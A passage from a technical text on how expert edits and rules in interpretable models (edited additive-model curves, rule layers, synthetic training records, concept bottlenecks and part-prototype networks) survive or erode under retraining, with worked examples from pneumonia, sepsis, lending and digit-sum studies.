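Whether that is a problem depends on what the expert meant. The model is right if she meant that a higher dose is never safer for the same patient with the same care. If she meant that the model should never rate the high-dose group as safer, she needs a constraint that compares groups of patients as they actually occur. Constraining a single input may also not be enough when other inputs are calculated from it. For example, a higher debt also raises the ratio of debt to income, so a constraint on debt alone doesn't guarantee that borrowing more never improves a credit score.

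## Edits made after training

Building a constraint into a model requires someone to know in advance what the model should do. But an expert often notices a problem only when she reads the trained model. She can then change a curve, leaf or rule directly, without further training.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One program learned rules from past cases, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it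 to decide whom to admit would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept their risk low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The researchers knew how to remove the asthma effect from a network, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, for instance about pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression because anyone could see its negative weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

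Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, two patterns the original project had not noticed.

An expert can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't change the average risk score. Suppose a patient with asthma has a log-odds score of −2.2, which is a 10% risk, and the asthma term contributes −0.4 to that score. Deleting the term raises her score to −1.8 and her risk to 14%. That may still be too low, since Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatic patients face a much higher risk outside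 hospital. Researchers can't estimate how much higher from the records, because most of these patients went to intensive care, so an expert would have to supply any positive value.

Whether to make this edit depends on how the model will be used. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original model is correct for a health insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care. The model needs the edit only before someone uses it to decide on treatment.

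### Editing curves in GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a browser tool for editing additive models without writing code. It shows one curve at a time, divided into bins. After selecting some bins, the user can

- drag their values up or down,
- replace them with a straight line between the first and the last,
- make them rise or fall steadily,
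- give them all the value of the leftmost or rightmost bin, or their average,
- set them to zero, which removes the feature's effect there.

The tool that makes a curve rise steadily changes the values as little as possible, giving more weight to bins with more cases. Suppose three neighbouring bins have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and contain 100, 30 and 10 patients. The value falls between the last two bins, so the tool sets both to their weighted average, 0.45. Users can also apply the tool to only part of a curve. One data scientist wanted to do this for insurance claims, which he expected to fall with age among the young and rise among the old.

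After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates accuracy for all cases in a sample, for the selected bins or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows which other features are unusual among the affected cases. Users can undo any edit and record their reasons for it, and must confirm every edit before saving the model.

Most edits barely change overall accuracy. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Wang's team, which included a physician, gave patients over 100 the same risk as slightly younger ones. Accuracy on the sample of 5,000 fell by 0.0004, or two patients. The figures for the selected bins were more informative, showing that the edit affected 28 patients, a disproportionate number of them women, and that the model now wrongly predicted death for two who survived. The physicians accepted these errors because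 they had no good evidence that people over 100 are at lower risk, and they didn't want the model to deny these patients care. The team also smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87 and removed the effect of asthma.

A physician on the team also edited a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, using data on 26,564 patients. The model assigned a higher risk to a body temperature of 96°F than to 95°F, which makes no physiological sense, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The risk dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors delay treatment at these temperatures to see whether fever medication works, and the physician flattened the dip. The physician raised the risk for very low blood pressure, even though many such readings are probably errors, because missing a sick child is worse than a false alarm.

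These cases show what a clinician can do with the tool, but not whether patients benefit. The physicians belonged to the research team, and Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for the edited sepsis model. They planned to adapt it for a large hospital and monitor it there.

Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model all gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about when to edit. The model gave a worse score to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because he didn't want the model to penalize people for having no debt. Another participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, which he found more "objective".

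Researchers in other fields use similar methods. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), experts adjust the curves of a model that finds the tops of severe storms in satellite images. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes training the most accurate additive model possible, then pruning or extending it on an expert's advice, even if that makes it less accurate.

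### Retraining an edited curve

The pneumonia and sepsis models come from gradient boosting, not from gradient descent on weights. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains that every curve starts at zero in boosting. The program then fits a small decision tree on one feature to the residuals, the differences between the recorded answers and the current predictions. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve and moves on to the next feature, as *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes. The method is called "gradient" boosting because the residuals give the direction in which each prediction should move to reduce the loss.

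Training from scratch therefore discards an edit. The new asthma curve starts at zero and becomes negative again, because the records still show that asthmatic patients died less often. Curves that nobody edited can also change. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing a feature before retraining would alter the curves of features correlated with it. A software update can change curves too. InterpretML, the library that trained these models, changed its default training procedure in February 2024, and its documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that the curves may differ from earlier ones.

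Continued training erodes the edit more slowly. Suppose 7% of asthmatic patients in the data died, but after the edit the model predicts 10% for all of them. In a common form of boosting, each pass changes the log-odds in the asthma bin by

$$\eta\,\frac{q - p}{p\,(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the predicted risk, $q$ is the observed rate and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For small $\eta$, this closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between $p$ and $q$. At a learning rate of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues used, the prediction falls to 8.5% after 69 passes and to about 7.1% after 300. If 10% of the asthmatic patients in the new data died instead, the residuals would average zero and the edit would stay.

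One can protect the edit from data that disagree with it by leaving the edited term out of further training. InterpretML's *Custom Interactions*, an example in the library's documentation, does this by training a second model that starts from the first model's predictions and learns only pair terms, then merging the two. The original curves do not change during this training. But a new pair term for asthma and age could relearn the asthma effect, so the second model should exclude every pair that includes asthma. Even then, correlated features such as wheezing can bring back part of the effect. The merge also treats any term missing from one model as zero, so it is worth comparing the edited curve before and after merging.

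The alternative is to repeat the edit after every training run. GAM Changer saves edits in a separate file and can apply them to a copy of the original model, but the saved values may not suit a new model. Suppose the old model gave patients in their late nineties a score of 0.5, and an expert set everyone over 100 to 0.5. If the new model gives patients in their late nineties 0.3, restoring the saved value creates a jump of 0.2 at age 100. Repeating the instruction "same as slightly younger patients" instead sets everyone over 100 to 0.3, which avoids the jump. One of the seven data scientists already had a program that worked this way, automatically smoothing curves, enforcing monotonicity and removing the effects of missing values.

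### Keeping rules in a layer outside the model

Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, store people's changes in a table outside the model, where training can't reach them. In their example, a lender approves applicants over 30 who have a master's degree and an income above 50,000. The lender then lowers the age limit to 26, but every past record follows the old policy. For each new applicant, the layer works as follows:

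1. The model makes a prediction, and a separate program finds an if-then rule that explains it.
2. If a user has changed that rule, the layer checks whether the applicant meets the old condition, the new one or both.
3. If the prediction already agrees with the changed rule, the layer leaves it alone.
4. If not, the layer moves the applicant across the old boundary and runs the model again. A 28-year-old, for example, becomes 31.
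5. The "soft" version of the layer returns the model's second answer. The "hard" version returns the answer that the user's rule requires.

The soft version still uses everything else the model has learned. If the model would refuse a 31-year-old with the same debts, it refuses the 28-year-old too. This is sensible for a lender who only wants to change the age limit, but it means the soft version can't guarantee that the rule will be followed. The hard version can, like a human rule with strict priority.

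Daly and colleagues tested the layer on four public datasets with logistic regression as the model. They took corrections from rules rather than from people. A program had learned these rules from the complete data, including the test cases, which favours the layer. In one test, the model started with 20% of the data and was retrained each time another 20% arrived. Soft rules improved accuracy between these retrainings and usually did better than hard ones, except on tic-tac-toe, where hard rules did best because a short list of rules describes the game almost perfectly.

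In another test, the model was trained on only 2% of the data and never retrained. Hard rules soon made it more accurate than a competing model that was retrained on newly labelled cases, ten at a time. With soft rules, it soon fell behind the competing model, because soft rules rely on the original model, which had learned very little.

Corrections stored outside a model can also help with new cases. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), a system turned simulated corrections for 299 questions into 24 short programs. On 1,201 other questions, the share of correct derived values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. When the corrections came from only half of the clinical trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had not just memorized answers. A person can inspect and approve the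 stored programs, although the underlying model is not interpretable.

A layer like Daly's survives continued training and training from scratch, as long as someone attaches it to the new model. After retraining, the explaining program may no longer produce the rule that the user changed, so the layer also checks its stored changes directly against each case. Soft rules can still stop working. For example, if the new model approves only people aged 33 or older, treating a 28-year-old as 31 no longer changes the answer.

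### Turning rules into training examples

Layers become harder to maintain as rules accumulate. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, a paper whose authors include the team behind the layer, therefore propose changing the training data so that any new model learns the rules. FROTE treats the training algorithm as a black box, and its procedure is as follows:

1. If the data's owner allows it, relabel or remove past records that contradict a rule.
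2. Choose some records that meet the rule's condition. For each, pick one of its five nearest neighbours that also meet it.
3. Create a new record between the two and give it the rule's answer.
4. Add a batch of such records and train the model from scratch. Keep the batch only if it improves a score that combines agreement with the rules and accuracy elsewhere.
5. Repeat up to 200 times, or until the new records amount to half the original dataset.

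An example rule is "approve applicants under 29 with an income above 150,000". One record describes a 24-year-old who earns 160,000, and a neighbouring record describes a 28-year-old who earns 200,000. A new record a quarter of the way from the first to the second describes a 25-year-old who earns 170,000, with the label "approve". If fewer than six records meet the rule's condition, FROTE temporarily drops parts of the condition to find similar records, then adjusts the new records to meet the full condition.

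Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight public datasets. They made the rules by extracting rules from a trained model and randomly altering them, for example by reversing a comparison. The table shows the average change from the starting data on held-out cases, in percentage points. "Agreement" is the share of cases covered by the rules for which the model gives the rules' answer. "F1 elsewhere" measures accuracy on all other cases, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

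| Dataset | Logistic regression: agreement | Logistic regression: F1 elsewhere | Random forest: agreement | Random forest: F1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | +35.4 | −2.3 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Nursery applications | +13.1 | −0.8 | +7.4 | 0.0 |
| Car evaluation | +10.9 | −2.6 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Contraceptive choice | +9.5 | −1.0 | +5.9 | 0.0 |
| Adult income | +7.5 | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
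| Breast cancer | +3.9 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations often larger than the averages. Still, the two models differed as one would expect, because logistic regression uses the same weights for every case, while each leaf of a random forest's trees covers only some cases. The added records helped most when no cases in the training data met a rule's condition, because there were no such cases to relabel.

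An additive model without pair terms would have a problem similar to logistic regression's. New records for a rule about young people with high incomes would also raise the model's scores for young people with low incomes and older people with high incomes.

Alkan and colleagues also compared FROTE with Daly's hard layer. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the hard layer raised agreement by about 20 points, compared with 4 to 5 for FROTE, but it also lowered F1 elsewhere by about 17 points. On the breast cancer data, the hard layer lowered F1 elsewhere by 27 to 31 points, while FROTE lowered it by at most 1.4.

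Daly's layer probably does so much damage outside the rules' conditions because it also reverses the answer for cases that meet the old condition but not the new one, and random alterations produce many such cases. The comparison didn't include a simpler layer that acts only where the new condition holds, which would always agree with the rule and leave every other answer unchanged. With a random forest on the income data, the soft layer improved the combined score by 0.114 and FROTE by only 0.036, although Alkan and colleagues say FROTE won everywhere.

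FROTE's records also lose influence as new data arrive. Suppose a leaf of a tree contains 100 made-up approvals, and then staff who still follow the old policy add 300 refusals. A model trained on all 400 records predicts a 25% chance of approval for that leaf. As with a penalty, the result is a compromise between the rule and the data, so the team would have to relabel the new records or run FROTE again.

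### Conflicting and outdated rules

Daly and colleagues assume that the rules in their table never conflict. If two did, the answer could depend on their order, because the program stops at the first rule that agrees with the model's prediction or changes it.

Alkan and colleagues resolve conflicts before training. They suggest removing the overlapping cases from both rules, assigning those cases a mixture of the two answers, or asking the experts to agree. If the cases are removed, the model learns them from the data. A mixture, like UMNAI's weighted sum, produces an answer that neither expert wanted. Conflicts may become common as rules accumulate. For some datasets, Alkan and colleagues couldn't find 15 or 20 compatible rules among 500, though these rules were randomly altered, and rules from real experts would probably conflict less often.

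An expert who is unsure of a rule can give it less than full confidence, and FROTE then gives the rule's answer to only some of the new records. Alkan and colleagues tried this with rules that were supposed to be wrong. On the wine data, accuracy where the rule applied rose by 45 points at 60% confidence and by 34 points at full confidence. These gains are surprisingly large for wrong rules, and the combined score fell by about a point in both cases, so the test is weak evidence for any particular level of confidence.

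When a policy ends, the table outside the model is the easiest to update, since deleting one entry restores the old behaviour immediately. With FROTE, the team has to remove the made-up records, restore the original labels and retrain, which it can do only if it kept track of both. In GAM Changer, a user can return to an earlier version of the curves, but that version lacks anything the model has learned since.

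Noticing that a rule is outdated is harder. Daly and colleagues suggest watching for a growing gap between the accuracy of soft and hard rules, which could mean that the model no longer reflects current decisions and needs retraining. They would move the rule from the layer into training as a constraint once the data reflect the new policy. *RuleChef* (2026) describes regular reviews in which a language model merges near-duplicate rules, narrows rules that are too broad and removes those that do more harm than good on the available data. Like UMNAI's monitoring system, these reviews could easily remove a rule that corrects misleading records, such as the asthma correction.

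The asthma correction could also become outdated. If a hospital began to treat more asthmatic patients at home and more of them died, the new records would support a positive value for asthma. A term locked at zero would keep the predicted risk too low, and the error would stay hidden until someone compared the predictions with those records.

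## Rules about learned concepts whose meaning can shift

A rule about asthma keeps its meaning during training because asthma is a field in the patient's record. In a concept bottleneck model for images, the rule "if the wing is black and the beak is long, predict species S" depends instead on two detectors, which are networks that training can adjust. If the detectors change, the rule can lose its meaning even if the rule itself is locked. KBANN had the same weakness because it relied on units keeping the meaning of their labels.

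A detector may still recognize black wings but add information about the species to its score (concept leakage). Or it may detect something else that happens to make the rule's answers right (a reasoning shortcut).

### Extra information in a concept's score

If the detectors and the final answer train together, the usual loss, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) writes it, has the form

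$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count. The first term can pull the detectors toward whatever helps the answer.

Suppose a locked rule uses the black-wing score $c$ directly as the probability of species S, but species T has black wings too. For a bird of species T, the answer's loss is $-\log(1-c)$ and the concept's loss is $-\lambda\log c$. If the detector can give each species its own score, the total is lowest where

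$$\frac{1}{1-c} = \frac{\lambda}{c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 3$, the detector's score settles at 0.75 for birds of species T and approaches 1 for those of species S. Both scores are above 0.5, so the detector has perfect concept accuracy, but its score now also reveals the species. The data contradicted the rule, which training couldn't change, so training changed the concept instead. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the score for species T would fall to 0.33, and the detector would classify their wings as not black.

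Leakage also undermines corrections. If an expert sees a score of 0.75 for an obviously black wing and raises it to 1, the model predicts species S with certainty, even though the bird belongs to species T. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before applying the rule would remove this leak, but the model could no longer tell the two species apart.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example from photographs of people, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps predict "male". It also proposes a test for such leakage. The test selects the concepts whose true values correlate least with the answer, then trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer from them, one using the human labels and the other using the model's scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information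 that the concepts themselves don't.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The excess was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version, where zero means no leakage. It was only 0.002 for an energy-based version, which scores how well image, concepts and answer fit together. These figures come from a single training run. *Measuring What Matters* attributes the energy-based model's low score to its predicting the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits such models with reducing leakage. A low leakage score therefore doesn't help someone whose rule is supposed to determine the answer.

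Leakage is hard to remove because it often helps accuracy. A few named concepts rarely capture everything in an image that matters for the answer, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its concepts alone can substantially reduce accuracy.

### Wrong concepts that satisfy the rule

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, give an example of a reasoning shortcut with handwritten digits. A detector reads two images, and a fixed rule adds the two readings. The training data give the correct sum for each pair but don't label the individual digits. They contain only four kinds of pair:

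$$0+6=6, \qquad 4+6=10, \qquad 2+8=10, \qquad 4+8=12.$$

If the detector reads every 4 as some digit $a$, it must read 6 as $10-a$, 8 as $12-a$, 0 as $a-4$ and 2 as $a-2$ to get the sums right. These are all valid digits for any $a$ from 4 to 9, so six solutions fit the data perfectly, but only $a = 4$ is correct. Marconato and colleagues found that training often ends at $a = 9$, probably because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9.

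| Digit in the image | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's reading | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The model misreads every digit but still gets every training sum right. The loss is already at its minimum, so gradient descent won't correct the readings, and more examples of the same four sums wouldn't help. The error appears only with a new pair, such as a 0 and a 2, for which the model answers $5+7=12$.

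Adding that pair to the training data with its correct sum would require $(a-4)+(a-2)=2$, which leaves only $a=4$. Labelling just the 4s would also work, as would training the same detector on a second rule. For example, if the model must also predict products, reading 4 and 6 as 9 and 1 gives 9 instead of 24.

The bird rule, "black wing and long beak", also has a shortcut, because it gives the same answer if the detectors are swapped and the black-wing unit responds to long beaks and the long-beak unit to black wings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries. The swap is harmless until someone adds a second rule that uses only black wings.

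A shifted concept can have worse consequences than a misidentified bird. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A detector that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop every time. But if engineers reuse the detector in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into pedestrians.

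Even complete data don't always prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained models to predict the sum of two digits from examples of every possible pair, using three methods of combining rules with networks. Among models that fitted the data almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. One reason is that a network that receives both images at once can output a pair of readings with the right total without identifying either digit. When each reading could depend only on its own image, none of the models learned a shortcut. But this restriction isn't enough for the four sums above, where the detector already processes each image separately.

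### Training the concepts first

A team can keep the answer's loss from changing the concept detectors by training them on concept labels alone, freezing them and then training the final part. Marconato and colleagues compared this with joint training on driving scenes. Their model detects 21 concepts, such as obstacles and a clear road, and applies fixed safety rules to choose among four actions. The table shows average F1 scores on test scenes.

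| Training of the concept detectors | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| First, on concept labels, then locked | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Together with the actions, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Together with the actions, without concept labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Joint training with concept labels improved the choice of actions by 3.4 points without making the concepts less accurate. It may have improved the concepts that matter most for driving. But leakage would produce the same pattern, since a score can carry extra information without crossing the threshold that decides whether a concept counts as present. The last row, for the model trained without concept labels, is less ambiguous. That model chose actions best and recognized concepts worst, so a team that compared models only on their actions would pick the one with the least meaningful rules.

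On the usual bird dataset, however, *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy for a model that learned its concepts first and used 16 of them (72.09%) than for one that learned 16 concepts jointly with the species (65.84%). The two models also differ in design, so the order of training may not explain the gap. The survey mentioned above cites a more direct finding from 2021 that joint training caused significant leakage even when the concepts were made uncorrelated.

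Training the concepts first doesn't remove every leak. A detector trained only on wing labels may be less confident about birds photographed over water, and a final part trained on its scores can use that lower confidence as a clue to the species. The final part can't learn such clues if it trains on the human labels instead. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) uses this arrangement because its method relies on corrected concepts improving the answers.

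Locking the detectors is the cautious choice when training continues without new concept labels. It prevents the new answers from changing what the detectors compute, but a detector may still fail on images from a new camera.

### What concept labels guarantee

Marconato and colleagues prove that concept labels rule out shortcuts completely if they cover every concept in every combination that can occur and the model fits them perfectly. Each learned concept then has its intended meaning. Few datasets have labels this complete, and the proof also assumes that each image determines its concepts unambiguously.

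With partial labels, the outcome depends on the method. In another digit experiment, the training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. The models had F1 scores between 85 and 99 for the sums, but almost every digit reading was wrong. The table shows the F1 score for the readings. DeepProbLog calculates the answer from the concept probabilities, while the other two methods add a penalty for breaking the rule.

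| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labels for some concepts | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| The same labels, plus a term that favours using all digits equally often | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

The added term suits digits, which occur about equally often, but it could do harm where some concepts are rare. In a smaller experiment, learning sums and products together raised the score for the readings to at least 98 with all three methods, without concept labels.

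Labels can also be wrong. In the driving data, annotators marked many concepts needed for "turn left" as absent when they were present, and the detectors learned to miss them. Even correct labels don't rule out leakage, as the black-wing example shows. They help keep a concept's meaning from shifting only in the training runs that use them.

### Reusing a person's corrections

When an expert overwrites a wrong concept, the correction normally applies to one image and then disappears. Steinmann and colleagues keep it in a memory. For each corrected image, the memory stores the correction and the image's encoding, the list of numbers that enters the detector's last layer. A new image then goes through the following steps:

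1. The program computes its encoding and finds the nearest one in memory.
2. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the stored correction to the new image.
3. Otherwise, it leaves the model's concepts unchanged.

The threshold should be as large as possible without making answers worse. If it is too large, a correction meant for one crow is applied to every dark bird.

Steinmann and colleagues simulated corrections by taking them from the true labels, and compared the memory with fine-tuning the model on the same images. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

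| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species in altered photographs | 64.8% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| Odd or even digit, very few 9s in training | 91.2% | 91.8% | 94.0% |
| Odd or even digit, misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 88.1% | 74.9% |

Fine-tuning was more accurate in two of the three tests. The bird test was also easy for the memory, because the corrections came from the original versions of the same photographs. Still, on the bird images where the memory intervened, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%.

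The memory is easier to maintain than a fine-tuned model. A person can read the stored corrections and delete a wrong one, whereas fine-tuning mixes them all into the weights. The memory can also flag new images that resemble past mistakes for an expert to check. On digits with misleading colours, it ranked mistakes above correct answers 83% of the time, compared with 66% for a method based on the model's own confidence.

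Retraining the detector is a problem for this design, and Steinmann and colleagues didn't test it. Training changes the encodings, so an old entry may end up close to unrelated images. The program would then apply the stored corrections to the wrong cases. A team could avoid this by also storing the corrected images, then recomputing their encodings and choosing a new threshold after each training run.

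### Adding rules to a learned rulebook

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that lets people add whole rules during training. Each rule in the model's rulebook specifies whether each concept must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. For each image, a network called the selector chooses a rule, and the model answers "yes" if the detected concepts satisfy it. During training, the selector gives each rule a probability, so gradient descent can adjust both the selector and the rules.

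A person can write a new rule into the book or restrict an existing one, for example by forbidding the use of a certain concept. Debot and colleagues tested adding rules on digit sums, with a rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules. Partway through training, they added correct rules such as "the sum is 8 if the first digit is 3 and the second is 5". In every run, the selector learned to use the new rules where they gave the right answer. The model's own faulty rules also improved until they were correct, including one that became "the sum is 8 if both digits are 4", probably because they no longer had to cover too many cases.

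This was a favourable test because the human rules were correct and consistent with the data. If the data contradict a human rule, the selector can avoid using it. Suppose the rulebook contains the rule for species S and the image shows a bird with a black wing and a long beak. The selector can still produce a "no" by choosing another rule, such as one that requires a red crest. Debot and colleagues prove that with three suitable rules, the selector can give any answer to any image, whatever its concepts. To discourage this, they add a loss term that favours rules resembling the cases they apply to, but the term covers only cases whose correct answer is "yes".

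The selector can also make up for missing concepts, because it takes the whole image as input. When Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, their model still got 94.7% of sums right, while models that had to rely on the remaining concepts got at most 77.6%. They rounded concept scores to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage, but information about the image can still affect the answer through the choice of rule.

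Prohibitions are safer than positive rules in this design. If every rule in the rulebook requires "not bald", the model can never predict wavy hair for someone it has detected as bald, whichever rule the selector chooses. Debot and colleagues verified this property for a model trained on celebrity photographs. The check covers every combination of concepts and takes little effort, so a team can repeat it after each training run. The guarantee still relies on the baldness detector.

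### Rejecting part of an image

Some models learn concepts that have no names. A part-prototype network stores small pieces of training images, such as a bird's head, and classifies a new image by how closely parts of it match the stored pieces. A person can look at each stored piece and judge whether it makes sense. Often it doesn't, because the network has stored a patch of sky or the text on an x-ray.

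Deleting such a prototype isn't enough, since further training can learn it again. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, therefore developed ProtoPDebug, which keeps a list of rejected parts and a list of approved ones. The network then trains further with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{remember}}.$$

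The forgetting term finds, for each class, the closest match between a prototype and a rejected part, and averages these matches over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\,\max_{p,\,f}\;\text{match}(p, f).$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $p$ is a prototype of class $y$, and $f$ is a part that the person has rejected for that class. One way to measure a match is $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the encodings of $p$ and $f$. The match is 0.90 at $d^2 = 0.1$ and 0.14 at $d^2 = 2$, so the penalty pushes a prototype away from a rejected part but has little effect once the prototype is far away. The remembering term pulls prototypes toward approved parts.

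In one test, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of three bird species. After one correction per square, the network did as well on new photographs as one trained without squares. A competing method, which penalizes attention to irrelevant pixels, did not reach that level even with a marked-up version of every training image.

Correcting for natural backgrounds took several rounds. For five bird species, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and prototypes focused more on the birds. But new problems appeared after the first corrections. When a person rejected the branches behind one species, the network began to rely on a chain instead. On chest x-rays, the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 in images from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over several rounds, a large gain, but the score is still far too low for diagnosis.

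The rejected parts are pieces of images, so they can also guide a model trained from scratch if the program encodes them again with the new network. Someone still has to inspect the new prototypes, because the list contains only mistakes that people have already found.

### Replaying concepts across tasks

Ordinary replay preserves old answers, which is not enough when wrong concepts can produce the same answers. In their work on continual learning, Marconato and colleagues therefore replay the concepts too. Their method, COOL, stores some old images together with the concept probabilities that the earlier model gave them. During training on a new task, it adds the following penalty, averaged over the replayed images:

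$$\alpha\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}\big) - \beta\,\log p_{\text{new}}(y),$$

where $y$ is the correct old answer, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and KL measures how far the new concept probabilities are from the old ones. Suppose the old model read an image as 4 with a probability of 0.9 and as 9 with a probability of 0.1. If new training reverses the two, KL rises from 0 to 1.76. The penalty therefore opposes the change even if a shortcut keeps all the sums correct.

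COOL also needs a few concept labels, because replay can only preserve concepts that were already right. Marconato and colleagues tested COOL on two sequences of tasks. In the first, models learned the four even-digit sums above and then sums of odd digits. In the second, they judged whether two objects had the same shape or colour, with new shapes and colours in each of five tasks. The table compares COOL with a strong method that replays only answers. "New combinations" are pairs that never appeared in training, such as an even digit with an odd one.

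| Task and concept labels | Method | Answers | Concepts | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, none | Answer replay | 41.4% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| | COOL | 38.8% | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Digits, 1% of examples | Answer replay | 76.2% | 49.3% | 7.3% |
| | COOL | 67.9% | 77.7% | 53.2% |
| Objects, none | Answer replay | 77.7% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| | COOL | 70.7% | 8.5% | 25.6% |
| Objects, 1% of examples | Answer replay | 73.3% | 19.1% | 24.9% |
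| | COOL | 83.2% | 85.9% | 91.1% |

Labels for just 1% of the examples (about 30 images per digit task and 12 per object task) made a large difference, but only with concept replay, the method COOL uses. With answer replay, the model learned good concepts for one task and lost them in the next. On the digit tasks, the answer replay model still gave more correct answers than COOL on the kinds of pairs it had trained on, so a team choosing by ordinary accuracy would have kept the model that relied on the shortcut.

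Keeping the rule fixed also helped. In a separate sequence of digit sums without shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues compared the fixed addition rule with a trainable final layer, using COOL for both. The model with the fixed rule got 71.9% of the sums right without any concept labels. The model with the trainable layer had concept labels for 10% of the examples and recognized 78.1% of the digits, but it got only 38.0% of the sums right because its final layer no longer added the digits correctly.

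COOL would also preserve the earlier model's mistakes, since it uses that model's concepts as the target. If an expert corrects a concept in one of the stored images, the team should replace the stored probability with her answer. Otherwise, each round of replay will train the detector back toward the error.

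## Effects on accuracy with new data

Added knowledge can survive training without making the model more accurate. A correct rule can reduce the number of examples the model needs, but a wrong rule that training can't change limits accuracy no matter how much new data is added.

### How many examples a rule can replace

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set $H$ of possible models, one of which is right in every case. It picks a model that fits all $m$ training examples, which are a random sample of the cases it will meet later. A model that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases fits all $m$ examples by luck with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Adding this up over every model in $H$, the chance that the learner picks such a bad model is at most

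$$|H|\,(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

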